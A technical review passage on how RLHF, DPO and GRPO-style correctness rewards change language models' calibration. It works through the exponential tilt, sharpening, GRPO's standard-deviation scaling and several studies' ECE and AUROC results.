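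The 0.98 doesn't mean the model was 98% sure of its answers. The trained model got 42.5% of the AIME problems right with an ECE of 0.370. Average confidence can exceed accuracy by at most the ECE, so it should be no higher than 0.795. The 0.98 and the ECE must therefore rest on different versions of token-probability confidence. Ma and colleagues define theirs as the product of all the token probabilities, but a 500-token solution with a probability of 0.98 for each token would score about 0.00004. The 0.98 is most likely an average per token. If so, the rise means that the model's wording and reasoning steps became more predictable to it, which is different from being surer of the answer.

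The table gives averages over five mathematics benchmarks. The column for overconfident groups shows a variant of ECE that leaves out groups whose accuracy exceeds their confidence.

| Confidence | Model | Accuracy | ECE | Error in overconfident groups | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token-probability | Before GRPO | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.312 | 0.776 |
| | After GRPO | 60.4% | 0.263 | 0.362 | 0.749 |
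| Stated | Before GRPO | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.426 | 0.609 |
| | After GRPO | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.363 | 0.532 |

Two of these averages differ from the printed ones (0.248 for ECE after GRPO and 0.796 for AUROC before it), which don't match the paper's own results for the five benchmarks. The error in overconfident groups is also higher than ECE here, which is impossible under the published formula. Ma and colleagues probably averaged it over the overconfident answers alone.

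The abstract describes severe damage to calibration, but the results in the table are more mixed. ECE fell for both token probabilities and stated confidence. The error in overconfident groups rose for token probabilities and fell for stated confidence. The clearest loss is in ranking, measured by AUROC. For stated confidence, AUROC fell on all five benchmarks and ended close to chance, although the reward never depended on what the model stated. For token probabilities, it fell on four of the five. On three code benchmarks, however, AUROC rose after GRPO, in one case from 0.659 to 0.788, so correctness rewards don't always make ranking worse.

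### Which explanations have been tested?

Ma and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to the objective itself. The expected correctness reward is the total probability of all right responses, so a model that splits its probability evenly between two right solutions earns the maximum. Their claim that any model that maximises the reward must put all its probability on one right response is therefore too strong. A model that earned the maximum would also be right every time, so its confidence would be justified. To explain overconfidence, they add that near-certainty should spread from the training questions to similar questions where the model's answer is wrong. That is plausible, but they support it with a short continuity argument and no experiment.

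Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, looked at ranking during training. They compared right and wrong responses to the same question and counted how often the right one had the higher average token probability. As GRPO raised the accuracy of a Qwen2.5-Math model, this measure steadily fell. They show that GRPO's updates follow the gradient of

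$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\ell(o_1) - \ell(o_2))\,(R_1 - R_2)\bigr]$$

where $o_1$ and $o_2$ are two responses to a question, $\ell$ is a response's average log-probability per token, and $R$ is its reward. For a pair with one right response, the product is the right response's lead over the wrong one. GRPO therefore increases the average lead, which isn't the same as putting more right responses in front. Suppose that in two pairs the right response leads by 0.1. If training changes one lead to 0.5 and the other to −0.1, the average doubles from 0.1 to 0.2, but the share of correctly ranked pairs drops from 100% to 50%.

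Wang and colleagues prove that GRPO can improve its objective while the ranking gets worse. They call this misalignment inevitable, but the proof doesn't show that the ranking must get worse. They interpret the curves as evidence that, in practice, GRPO overfits easy questions and raises the probability of right and wrong responses together. A modified GRPO that gives more weight to badly ranked pairs avoided the decline, which supports their diagnosis. However, the modified version also discarded some training responses as unreliable, so the change in weighting may not be the only reason it avoided the decline.

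*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) reports a firmer result on a narrower problem, where models predict the probability of chance outcomes such as those of biology experiments. GRPO made the predictions overconfident, and removing its division by the group's standard deviation fixed this. That division can't explain the decline Wang and colleagues saw, because they had already removed it.

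### A final token that repeats the reasoning

Confidence may also look high because of where researchers read it. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, studied tasks that end in a single choice, such as a multiple-choice letter or a verdict of "Safe" or "Unsafe" on a user's prompt. The probability of that last token served as the model's confidence. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on 500 examples per task, using either SFT or GRPO, and tested them on two datasets for each task. These are the results for the smallest model on CommonsenseQA:

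| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy + ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.675 | 0.299 | 0.974 |
| After SFT | 0.686 | 0.074 | 0.759 |
| After GRPO | 0.737 | 0.244 | 0.981 |

GRPO lowered ECE in all 12 combinations of model and dataset because accuracy rose, as it did with PPO on preferences. The sum of accuracy and ECE, which is the upper limit on average confidence, averaged 0.983 before GRPO and 0.993 after. The models were already extremely overconfident before GRPO and remained so, although the abstract describes RLVR as producing extremely overconfident models.

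To find out why, Yaldiz and colleagues drew 64 responses per training question from the models before any of this training. In 95% to 99.9% of the responses, depending on the model and task, the last token had a probability above 0.99, whether the choice was right or wrong. Then, where a model had chosen one label with near-certainty, they replaced its reasoning with text from another example that ended in a different label and had the model choose again. It switched to the new label in 92% to 100% of cases, again with a probability close to 1. The last token repeats the conclusion of the reasoning before it, so its probability reflects how clearly the text points to a label and carries almost no information about whether the label is right.

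This is a direct and convincing test of confidence measured by the final token's probability, but it doesn't show that the model has no usable uncertainty. Suppose 45 of the 64 responses to a question conclude A and 19 conclude B, each with a final token at 0.99. Sampled confidence in A is then about 0.70. The uncertainty is in the variation between chains of reasoning, which the final token's probability doesn't reflect.

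A correctness reward doesn't favor better-calibrated responses, because a right answer gets a reward of 1 whether its last token has a probability of 0.7 or 0.99. Yaldiz and colleagues conclude that GRPO can't improve calibration because the model never produces a well-calibrated response for it to reinforce. That is true of their models, but GRPO wouldn't have improved calibration even if their responses had varied more in confidence.

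The much better calibration after SFT is harder to interpret. The datasets contain no example reasoning, so the SFT models learned to output the choice directly, while the GRPO models reasoned first. Without reasoning, the model makes its choice at the last token, and cross-entropy on that token is a proper scoring rule for the choice. The gap between 0.074 and 0.244 could come from the training method, the presence of reasoning, or both. Training with SFT on worked solutions, or with GRPO on direct answers, would separate the two effects.

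### What each kind of feedback rewards

Preference feedback sets no fixed reward or penalty for abstaining. A rater who knows that an answer is wrong may well prefer "I don't know", but a rater who can't tell may prefer the answer. Written grading rules can also favor the answer. Kalai and colleagues found that only one of ten benchmarks, WildBench, offers partial credit for abstaining. It has a language model grade responses on a scale from 1 to 10, and they read its rules as suggesting that "I don't know" may score below a fair answer with made-up facts.

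The table's entries for a correctness reward follow from its definition, while those for preference feedback are tendencies that depend on the raters and the reward model.

| Response | Preference feedback | Correctness reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged right answer | Can score below the same answer without the hedge | 1, the same as a confident right answer |
| Confident wrong answer | Can win if the rater or reward model misses the error | 0, the same as a hedged wrong answer |
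| Abstention | Can beat an obvious error, but may lose to a plausible one | 0, the same as a wrong answer, so any guess with a chance of being right earns more on average |

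## Why do both kinds of training concentrate probability on one answer?

Preference feedback and correctness rewards score responses differently, but both kinds of training adjust the model to raise its average reward. Each response counts towards that average in proportion to its probability, so the average is highest when the model puts all its probability on the response with the highest reward. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li et al., 2024) gives the example of a question on which 51% of raters prefer answer A and 49% prefer answer B. An accurate reward model scores A only slightly higher than B, but the language model earns the most reward by giving A every time. A model trained with cross-entropy to imitate the raters' choices would give A 51% of the time.

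### The penalty for leaving the starting model

In RLHF, developers usually hold this tendency back with a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which is normally the version after SFT. For one prompt, the quantity they maximise is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

Here $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability of response $y$ before training, $\pi(y)$ is its probability after training, $r(y)$ is its reward, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if training changes nothing and grows as $\pi$ becomes more different from $\pi_0$.

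At the best $\pi$, moving a little probability from one response to another can't raise $J$. This means that $r(y) - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$ must have the same value for every response, and solving for $\pi(y)$ gives

$$\pi(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. This formula is called the exponential tilt. With only two answers, $Z$ cancels, and training multiplies the starting odds by $e^{(r_A - r_B)/\beta}$.

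Suppose a model gives answer A 80% of the time and answer B 20% of the time, which is odds of 4 to 1. Raters prefer A 60 to 40, so an accurate reward model scores A higher than B by $\ln 1.5$. Training with $\beta = 1$ multiplies the odds by 1.5, to 6 to 1, so the model now gives A about 86% of the time. The table shows results for other starting points and weaker penalties.

| Share of answer A before training | After, β = 1 | After, β = 0.5 | After, β = 0.1 | After, no penalty |
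|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 86% | 90% | 99.6% | 100% |
| 50% | 60% | 69% | 98% | 100% |
| 20% | 27% | 36% | 94% | 100% |

The trained model matches the raters' 60% only when $\beta$ is 1 and the starting model had no preference of its own. Xiao and colleagues call the mismatch an algorithmic bias, because it remains even if the reward model captures the raters' preferences perfectly. They also show that replacing the KL divergence with other measures of distance in the same family doesn't remove it. The tilt doesn't always concentrate probability, though. When the raters disagree with the starting model and the penalty is strong, as in the bottom row, training makes the split more even.

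If the question is whether to suggest coffee or tea, 60% is an obvious target. If the question has a right answer, the target is the chance that A is right, and 86% could be a better figure than 60%. Bayes' rule also multiplies odds when it combines independent pieces of evidence, so 86% would be exactly right if the model's 80% was calibrated and the raters' preference amounted to one new piece of evidence favouring A by 3 to 2. But raters often know what the training text already contains, in which case the tilt counts the same evidence twice. With $\beta = 0.1$, the tilt also multiplies the odds by 1.5 ten times, as if ten independent pieces of evidence had arrived instead of one. Developers choose $\beta$ to get good responses, so there is no reason to expect their choice to keep the model calibrated.

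### Preference collapse

A weak penalty can produce a model that ignores a large minority of raters. Xiao and colleagues use the term preference collapse mainly for a different case, in which the starting model favours one response so strongly that the raters' views hardly matter. If the starting model favours response A over response B by 10,000 to 1 and raters prefer B by 80 to 20, the tilt at $\beta = 1$ still leaves the odds at 2,500 to 1 in favour of A.

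To check whether such odds occur in practice, they sampled two responses to each prompt from Llama-2-7B and the smaller OPT-1.3B and compared their probabilities. The relative probability of one response was usually close to 0 or 1, whereas the reward model's preferences were spread much more evenly between 0 and 1.

The researchers aren't sure why this happens, but they suspect that length is the cause. If the average token has a probability of 0.8, adding a 40-token sentence makes a response about 7,500 times less likely, even if the answer is the same. If probability collapsed onto the shorter response, the model's sampled confidence in that answer would not change. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about confidence in answers.

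### Why DPO keeps widening the gap

DPO uses the same penalty without a reward model. Its loss for one pair of responses, where the rater chose $y_c$ and rejected $y_r$, is

$$L = -\ln \sigma(\beta m), \qquad m = \ln\frac{\pi(y_c)}{\pi_0(y_c)} - \ln\frac{\pi(y_r)}{\pi_0(y_r)}$$

The margin $m$ measures how far training has moved the odds towards the chosen response. The slope of the loss is $-\beta\,(1 - \sigma(\beta m))$, which is negative for every $m$, so a wider margin always lowers the loss and no finite margin minimizes it. The table shows this for $\beta = 1$ and a model that gave the chosen response 80% of the time before training.

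| Margin | Loss | Share of the chosen answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 80% |
| 1 | 0.313 | 92% |
| 2 | 0.127 | 97% |
| 5 | 0.007 | 99.8% |

The pressure weakens as the margin grows. At a margin of 5, the slope is about 1% of what it was at the start, so in practice the margin stops growing when training ends. A weaker penalty allows much larger shifts. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin has to reach 50 before the loss falls to 0.007.

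Disagreement among raters would also limit the margin. If the data contained 100 judgments of the same pair, 60 for A and 40 for B, the loss would be lowest at $\beta m = \ln 1.5$. With $\beta = 1$ and starting odds of 4 to 1, A's probability would again be 86%, because DPO then has the same optimum as RLHF with an accurate reward model. But preference datasets often contain only one judgment per pair, which has the same effect as a vote of 100 to 0. A model that can't tell similar pairs apart still has to average over the raters' disagreements, but a model large enough to memorise individual pairs doesn't. One proposed version of DPO caps the margin.

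This derivation fits the Mistral-7B result from Nakkiran and colleagues, in which the model was significantly miscalibrated after DPO but not after SFT. It doesn't give the expected size of the effect for a given dataset and number of training steps.

### What the formula predicts for a correctness reward

With a reward of 1 for right responses and 0 for wrong ones, the tilt multiplies the probability of every right response by $e^{1/\beta}$ and then renormalises. Suppose a model solves a problem by a familiar method with probability 0.30, solves it by an unusual method with probability 0.03, and gets it wrong with probability 0.67. At $\beta = 1$, training raises the probabilities of the two solutions to 0.52 and 0.05 and lowers the probability of a wrong response to 0.43.

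Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, prove that training raises the probability of each correct solution in proportion to its starting probability, which they call reinforcement bias. The familiar method gains 0.22 and the unusual one 0.02. The researchers treat this bias as one cause of the loss of variety after RLVR. But the familiar method is still ten times as likely as the unusual one, so this bias alone doesn't make the model favour the familiar method more strongly.

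The other result, selection bias, does change the ratio. Training can reward only the solutions the model produces. In eight attempts, the familiar method has a 94% chance of appearing at least once, and the unusual one has a 22% chance. If only the familiar method appears, training raises its probability to 0.54 and lowers the probabilities of the unusual method and the wrong responses. The unusual method falls to 0.02, so the ratio becomes 27 to 1.

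Both biases concern the choice between right solutions, so neither explains why a model would be confident in a wrong answer. Gai and colleagues point out that the opposite happens with errors, where the most likely one loses the most probability. If the model sometimes finds the right answer to a training question, the formula predicts that it will give that answer more often, which is what the developers want.

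The formula also assumes a KL penalty. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet et al., 2026) notes that some recent RLVR methods leave it out. Without the penalty, the formula no longer describes the end point of training, but selection bias remains because the model still has to produce a solution before the check can reward it.

### Sharpening as raising probabilities to a power

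Confident errors are easier to explain if training teaches the model a habit that carries over to questions it hasn't seen. One such habit would be putting more probability on whichever answer is already most likely, which researchers call sharpening. In its simplest mathematical form, sharpening raises each probability to a power greater than one and renormalises.

Suppose a calibrated model gives three answers to a question probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. On questions like this one, its most probable answer is then right 50% of the time, the second 30% and the third 20%. Raising the probabilities to the power 4 gives 0.0625, 0.0081 and 0.0016, and dividing these by their sum, 0.0722, gives new probabilities of 0.87, 0.11 and 0.02.

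| Power | Sampled confidence in the favourite | How often the favourite is right | How often a single sampled answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no sharpening) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Very large | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The favourite is right no more often than before, but the model looks much more confident in it. The last column shows why a correctness reward encourages this. In this example, a single answer earns 0.38 on average before sharpening and 0.47 at power 4, although the model has learned nothing about the question. Confidence rises by 37 points over the same range, compared with 9 for accuracy.

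Matrenok and colleagues give a related reason to expect sharpening. Raising the chance of success from 90% to 100% on an easy problem adds as much reward as raising it from 0% to 10% on a hard one. The easy problem only requires the model to concentrate on a solution it already produces, whereas the hard one may require a new way of reasoning.

Sharpening can also damage the ranking of answers by confidence across questions, which a simple rescaling of confidence wouldn't do. Suppose one question has two possible answers with probabilities 0.55 and 0.45, and another has a top answer at 0.50 and ten alternatives at 0.05 each. Sharpening at power 4 raises confidence in the first question's top answer to 0.69 and in the second's to 0.999. The order reverses because a top answer gains more against many weak alternatives than against a single strong one. If the model was calibrated before sharpening,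 it is now more confident in the answer that is less likely to be right.

The effect of the power also depends on whether it applies to answers or to whole responses. Suppose a model writes answer X in one wording, with probability 0.40, and answer Y in three wordings, with probability 0.20 each. Y is the more likely answer, at 0.60. Raising the probabilities of the four responses to the power 4 gives X a share of 84%, making it the more likely answer instead.

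Karan and Du (2025) prove in *Reasoning with Sampling* that lowering the sampling temperature, a common way to make a model's output less random, isn't the same as sharpening whole responses. A lower temperature raises each next token's probability to a power without accounting for how the response will continue. If the three wordings of Y share their first token, a temperature of 0.5 (power 2) gives X a 31% share, while applying the same power to whole responses gives it 57%.

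### How much of RLVR is sharpening?

Karan and Du tested how much sharpening could improve a model's accuracy without further training. Their algorithm samples approximately from the model's response probabilities raised to the power 4. It repeatedly picks a random point in a draft response, rewrites everything after that point, and uses the probabilities of the old and new versions to decide which one to keep. On 500 competition mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B got 49.6% right with ordinary sampling, 69.0% with low-temperature sampling and 74.8% with their algorithm. After GRPO training on similar problems, the same model got 78.5%. Sharpening therefore added 25 points, compared with 29 from GRPO. On programming problems, which were not part of the GRPO training, the algorithm did slightly better than the GRPO-trained model (57.3% against 53.7%).

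Similar accuracy alone doesn't prove that GRPO works by sharpening, but Karan and Du also examined the responses. The GRPO-trained model's responses were clustered among those that were most probable under the original model, even more tightly than their sampler's responses were. When each model had many attempts at a problem, GRPO's advantage tapered off, as one would expect if training had made the model repeat itself.

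Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, argue that sharpening isn't enough. They trained the same models with the same reinforcement learning code and changed only the reward. One version rewarded correct answers, and the other rewarded responses to which the starting model gave high probability, which is sharpening by definition. For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, training on likelihood peaked at 63.5% on the same 500 problems and then fell to 19.6%, while training on correctness ended at 66.9%.

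The collapse happens because every extra token multiplies a response's probability by a number no greater than 1, so the likeliest response tends to be very short. When Mittal and colleagues computed the likelihood over a fixed length, the final result was 60.0%. This shows that the likelihood of whole responses is a poor training objective, but correctness rewards could still work by concentrating probability on the answers a model already favours.

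Their own data allow a more direct comparison. If training only sharpened a model's distribution over answers, its accuracy on a single attempt could approach, but not exceed, the accuracy of its favourite answer before training. A majority vote over 16 samples gives a rough estimate of that favourite. These are the results for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct:

| Model and method | 500 competition problems | Minerva Math |
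|---|---|---|
| Before training, one attempt | 58.3% | 23.0% |
| Before training, majority of 16 attempts | 66.3% | 27.2% |
| After training on correctness, one attempt | 66.9% | 27.2% |

On both sets, the trained model's single attempts are about as accurate as the untrained model's majority vote. Sharpening would produce this match, but the two could also be equally accurate while getting different questions right.

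The evidence against sharpening is stronger on harder problems. Mittal and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B-Instruct on recent competition sets, including AIME, and found that sharpening through sampling did worse than ordinary sampling. Training on correctness did best, and also raised the chance of at least one right answer in several attempts. But their sampler may have been faulty. At power 1 it should behave like ordinary sampling, yet it scored 47.7% on the 500 problems, compared with 58.3% for ordinary sampling. Their starting models had also been through post-training, so they may have had less to gain from sharpening than the two Qwen base models that Karan and Du used.

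Matrenok and colleagues think sharpening dominates. They base this view on earlier studies, but their own results are consistent with it. They took two models that had not yet had reinforcement learning for reasoning, trained them on competition mathematics, and tested them on the 2026 AIME problems, which were published after both models. Training on the usual correctness reward clearly improved first-attempt results, but the gain shrank as the number of attempts grew. When they changed the training to favour at least one success in two or four attempts, the models usually lost some of the first-attempt gain but did better with many attempts. Part of the shrinkage would happen under any method, because a starting model that solves a problem in some of its attempts is likely to solve it at least once in many, which leaves less room for improvement.

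The three studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Sharpening can account for most of the gain in accuracy when the starting model's most likely answer is often right, but it can't help much when that answer is usually wrong, so any gains there must come from something else. All three studies are about accuracy, so the link to calibration is an inference. It agrees with Nakkiran and colleagues' finding that instruct models reasoning step by step were underconfident on grade-school problems and overconfident on harder ones.

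### How GRPO's scaling adds overconfidence

Bereket and Leskovec show that the training algorithm can also concentrate probability, even when the objective favours calibration. In their experiments on predicting chance outcomes, the reward is the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. This is a proper scoring rule, so a model that maximises it should be calibrated.

The experiments compared GRPO with PPO and with RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), which scores each sample against the average reward of the other samples in its group. In the synthetic task, questions fell into 20 categories, each with its own fixed chance of a "yes". In the biological task, Qwen3-4B predicted whether reducing a gene's activity would strongly affect a cell. AUROC is the chance that a case where the event happened got a higher prediction than one where it didn't.

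| Algorithm | ECE, synthetic | AUROC, synthetic | ECE, genes | AUROC, genes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.036 | 0.72 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.040 | 0.72 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 0.038 | 0.72 |

In the synthetic task, GRPO's predictions moved to 0.01, the lowest available value, for every category with a true chance below one half, and to 0.99, the highest, for every category above it. All four algorithms had nearly the same accuracy when a prediction above 0.5 counted as a "yes", so a developer who checked only accuracy would not have noticed the overconfidence.

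The cause is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. Suppose an event has a true chance of 70% and a group contains two predictions, 0.7 and 0.8. If the event happens, the 0.8 prediction gets a reward 0.13 higher than the 0.7 prediction. If it doesn't happen, the 0.8 prediction gets a reward 0.41 lower. Since 0.7 × 0.13 is less than 0.3 × 0.41, the 0.8 prediction gets a lower reward on average, and training without the division correctly lowers its probability.

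In a group of two, dividing by the standard deviation turns every win into +1 and every loss into −1, whatever its size. The prediction of 0.8 wins 70% of the time, so its average score is 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, and GRPO makes it more likely. The same would happen with 0.9 against 0.8, and with 0.99 against 0.9. The division removes the scoring rule's heavy penalty for confident mistakes, which would otherwise discourage overconfidence.

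Larger groups reduce the effect. Bereket and Leskovec calculate that in a large group with predictions spread evenly from 0.01 to 0.99, the division does almost no harm. But as predictions gather on one side of 0.5, rewards vary more when the unlikely outcome occurs, so the division shrinks the penalty for overconfidence more than the reward for being right. The predictions then become more extreme, which strengthens the bias. Bereket and Leskovec found the same bias when they repeated the calculation for the Brier score, though they didn't train a model with it.

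Ordinary RLVR grades answers instead of stated probabilities, so this result doesn't directly apply to it. With rewards of 1 and 0, dividing by the standard deviation only changes how much each question counts. If a share $s$ of a group's samples is right, the total gain of the right samples is proportional to $s(1-s)$ without the division and to $\sqrt{s(1-s)}$ with it. A question the model gets right in seven of eight attempts has 44% of the weight of an evenly split question without the division, and 66% with it. GRPO therefore gives relatively more weight to turning seven right answers out of eight into eight, which plausibly encourages concentration, but Bereket and Leskovec's experiments don't test this.

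### Is a repeated answer a confident answer?

One objection to OpenAI's graph of GPT-4's calibration before and after preference training applies to much of this section. Suppose the information in a model supports a 70% chance that the answer to a question is yes. If the model must reply with one word and should be right as often as possible, it should always reply yes, which is right 70% of the time. Replying yes in 70% of samples and no in the rest would be right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). A model trained to answer well should therefore put all its probability on yes, and that probability no longer measures how likely yes is to be true.

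A base model's probability for a word is a prediction about text, and on a short factual question it can also serve as the model's confidence in the answer. After reinforcement learning, the probability instead reflects how the model chooses a reply. A model that assigns high probability to one answer, or gives it in most samples, may therefore still have information about its uncertainty.

In principle, a model that always replies yes could still write "70%" when a user asks how likely the answer is to be right. Whether it does depends on how the training rewards those numbers. But in some of Leng and colleagues' PPO runs, and after GRPO in Ma and colleagues' tests, stated confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

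The objection explains why sampled confidence and token-probability confidence go wrong, but it doesn't make them accurate. A system that uses them to decide when to call in a human will still get a number that is too high. How much information they keep depends on how far training has gone. For a single-token answer, taking the fourth root of the probabilities 0.87, 0.11 and 0.02 and renormalising brings back approximately 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. This may be why one fixed correction repaired the multiple-choice calibration of Anthropic's preference-trained models. If training has pushed an answer's probability to 100%, the earlier probabilities can't be recovered from it.

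The argument is weaker for problems that need long reasoning, because it assumes the model can identify its most likely answer before it replies. A model that works through a problem step by step usually can't do this, so different attempts can end in different answers even after heavy training. In those cases, the spread of answers across samples still gives some information about uncertainty.

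## Does the source of the feedback matter, or the way the model is trained on it?

Researchers usually study preference feedback with PPO or DPO, and correctness rewards with GRPO. When the two kinds of feedback affect calibration differently, the cause could be the judge (raters or an automatic check) or the training method. PPO and GRPO are policy-gradient methods, which train on scored samples of the model's own responses, while DPO trains on existing pairs of better and worse responses. Policy-gradient training and DPO can each use either judge, so there are four combinations.

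### Four combinations of judge and method

Alibaba's Qwen team has used all four combinations of feedback source and training method. It trained Qwen2 with DPO on preference data (*Qwen2 Technical Report*, 2024). For Qwen2.5, it reversed the usual pairing of DPO with preferences and GRPO with correctness. *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) describes DPO on about 150,000 pairs in which the better response had passed checks, such as matching a known answer, and the worse one had failed them. The team then ran GRPO with scores from a reward model trained to judge helpfulness, truthfulness and similar qualities. For the largest Qwen3 models, it ran GRPO on 3,995 problems with automatic checks (*Qwen3 Technical Report*, 2025).

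Researchers have tested calibration in all four combinations, but the main evidence on DPO with automatically checked pairs comes from one experiment in *Know When You're Wrong*, by Xie, Liu and Yao of Amazon.

| Judge | Policy gradient (PPO or GRPO) | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Raters, or a reward model trained on their choices | Leng and colleagues report higher ECE and lower AUROC than after SFT, though ECE rose in only 11 of their 24 comparisons | Nakkiran and colleagues: Mistral-7B significantly miscalibrated. Leng and colleagues: ECE up in 6 of 12 comparisons |
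| Automatic check | Ma and colleagues: average confidence up from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Yaldiz and colleagues: ECE down as accuracy rose, confidence still close to 1 | Xie and colleagues: ECE down, AUROC slightly down |

None of these studies tests all four combinations on the same starting model, and they differ in their tasks and in how they measure confidence. The results for the four combinations therefore can't be compared directly.

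Two of the experiments already described show that both the training method and the reward can matter. Bereket and Leskovec kept the automatic reward fixed and found that GRPO made predictions overconfident where PPO did not. Leng and colleagues kept PPO but replaced the reward model with one retrained to penalise high confidence on bad responses, which mostly lowered ECE. Xie and colleagues compared methods most directly, by training with SFT, GRPO and DPO on the same questions and right answers.

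### One dataset and three kinds of training

Xie and colleagues started from Qwen3-4B-Instruct and drew 5,000 training examples for each of seven tasks. Four tasks require a label: answering yes/no questions about a passage (BoolQ), sorting news by topic (AG News), answering questions about everyday knowledge (CommonsenseQA) and choosing the best ending for a text (HellaSwag). The other three require an open answer: GSM8K, TriviaQA, and TriviaQA with retrieved documents. The researchers trained each version for 1,600 steps.

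They measured confidence in two ways. For a label, they divided the probability of the chosen label by the total probability of all allowed labels. For an open answer, they asked the model, "Is this answer correct? Answer only Yes/No", and divided the probability of "Yes" by the total probability of "Yes" and "No". The training data also included these yes/no questions.

SFT trained the model to imitate the correct labels and answers, and GRPO used a correctness reward. For DPO, the preferred response was the SFT target, and the rejected response was a randomly chosen wrong label or, for GSM8K and TriviaQA answers, an empty string. None of the three methods used human preferences, so the DPO results show the method's effect when preferences are assigned automatically, but can't show how raters' tastes affect confidence.

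The table gives averages over the seven tasks, then accuracy and average confidence on the four label tasks alone. The average confidence comes from the paper's figures for ten equal groups of answers.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, label tasks | Confidence, label tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 | 82.0% | 98.5% |
| SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 | 88.7% | 88.2% |
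| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 | 85.5% | 99.4% |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 | 87.5% | 99.4% |

In Xie and colleagues' experiments, ECE fell from the starting model's level on all seven tasks after both GRPO and DPO. They attribute this to higher accuracy, and the label tasks support that explanation, since confidence rose by about one percentage point while accuracy rose by 3.6 points after GRPO and 5.5 after DPO. Yaldiz and colleagues saw the same pattern after GRPO. Xie and colleagues write in their abstract that GRPO and DPO "degraded confidence reliability", which their results mostly don't support if the comparison is with the starting model. They may mean compared with SFT, which left the model much better calibrated than either method did.

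Average AUROC was unchanged after GRPO, with small gains on four tasks and losses on three. It fell after DPO, but almost all of the decline came from GSM8K, where AUROC dropped from 0.773 to 0.629. The average on the other six tasks was 0.812 before DPO and 0.811 after it. The GSM8K figure depends on roughly 80 wrong answers, and the way confidence was measured may have contributed to the drop. The researchers looked only at the 20 likeliest tokens and counted a missing "Yes" or "No" as zero, so every answer for which "No" fell outside the top 20 tied at a confidence of exactly 1. After DPO, nine of the ten groups of GSM8K answers had an average confidence of 1.000, and their accuracy showed no clear trend.

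Yaldiz and colleagues left open whether SFT calibrated their models better only because those models answered without reasoning. Xie and colleagues' comparison also helps answer this. Every version seems to have answered the label tasks with just a label, yet ECE on those tasks averaged 0.02 after SFT and 0.14 after GRPO, so the gap doesn't depend on reasoning.

### Why GRPO and DPO both jump at 50%

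The methods' effects are clearer on TriviaQA without documents. Xie and colleagues sorted the answers by confidence into ten equal groups. The table shows the accuracy and average confidence of the middle groups.

| Group | Starting model | SFT | GRPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 24% right, 0.23 | 15% right, 0.23 | 17% right, 0.00 | 18% right, 0.00 |
| 4 | 34% right, 0.98 | 23% right, 0.31 | 30% right, 0.00 | 27% right, 0.00 |
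| 5 | 45% right, 1.00 | 44% right, 0.46 | 44% right, 0.01 | 42% right, 0.29 |
| 6 | 59% right, 1.00 | 64% right, 0.64 | 67% right, 0.96 | 62% right, 1.00 |
| 7 | 74% right, 1.00 | 81% right, 0.78 | 79% right, 1.00 | 88% right, 1.00 |

After SFT, confidence followed accuracy closely. After GRPO and DPO, it jumped from about 0 to about 1 where accuracy passed 50%. The starting model's confidence jumped similarly but too early, where only about a third of its answers were right. The DPO version's average confidence and accuracy on this task were both 53%, but its ECE was still 0.172 because it was underconfident where its accuracy was low and overconfident where it was high.

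The training settings are enough to predict this jump. Suppose answers of a certain kind are right 60% of the time and the model can't tell which ones are right. Under SFT, cross-entropy is lowest when the model gives "Yes" a probability of 60%.

In the DPO data, "Yes" is the preferred judgment for 60% of these answers and "No" for the other 40%. The loss is lowest when training multiplies the odds of "Yes" by $(0.6/0.4)^{1/\beta}$. Xie and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.05, so the multiplier is $1.5^{20}$, or about 3,300. A model that started at even odds would end up giving "Yes" a probability of 99.97%. For answers that are right 40% of the time, the same calculation gives 0.03%.

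Under GRPO, "Yes" earns 0.6 on average and "No" earns 0.4. With a KL penalty of 0.001, the exponential tilt multiplies the odds of "Yes" by $e^{0.2/0.001} = e^{200}$, which makes "Yes" almost certain.

This explains why two such different methods gave nearly the same result. Right-or-wrong grading with a weak penalty rewards the better guess, which changes from "No" to "Yes" at 50%. The calculation explains the shape of the results better than the exact numbers, because the model's starting odds were far from even and 1,600 steps may not reach the optimum. It also implies that DPO needn't inflate confidence, since the same pairs would give exactly 60% with $\beta = 1$ and even starting odds. Xie and colleagues used only one value of $\beta$, so their data can't confirm this.

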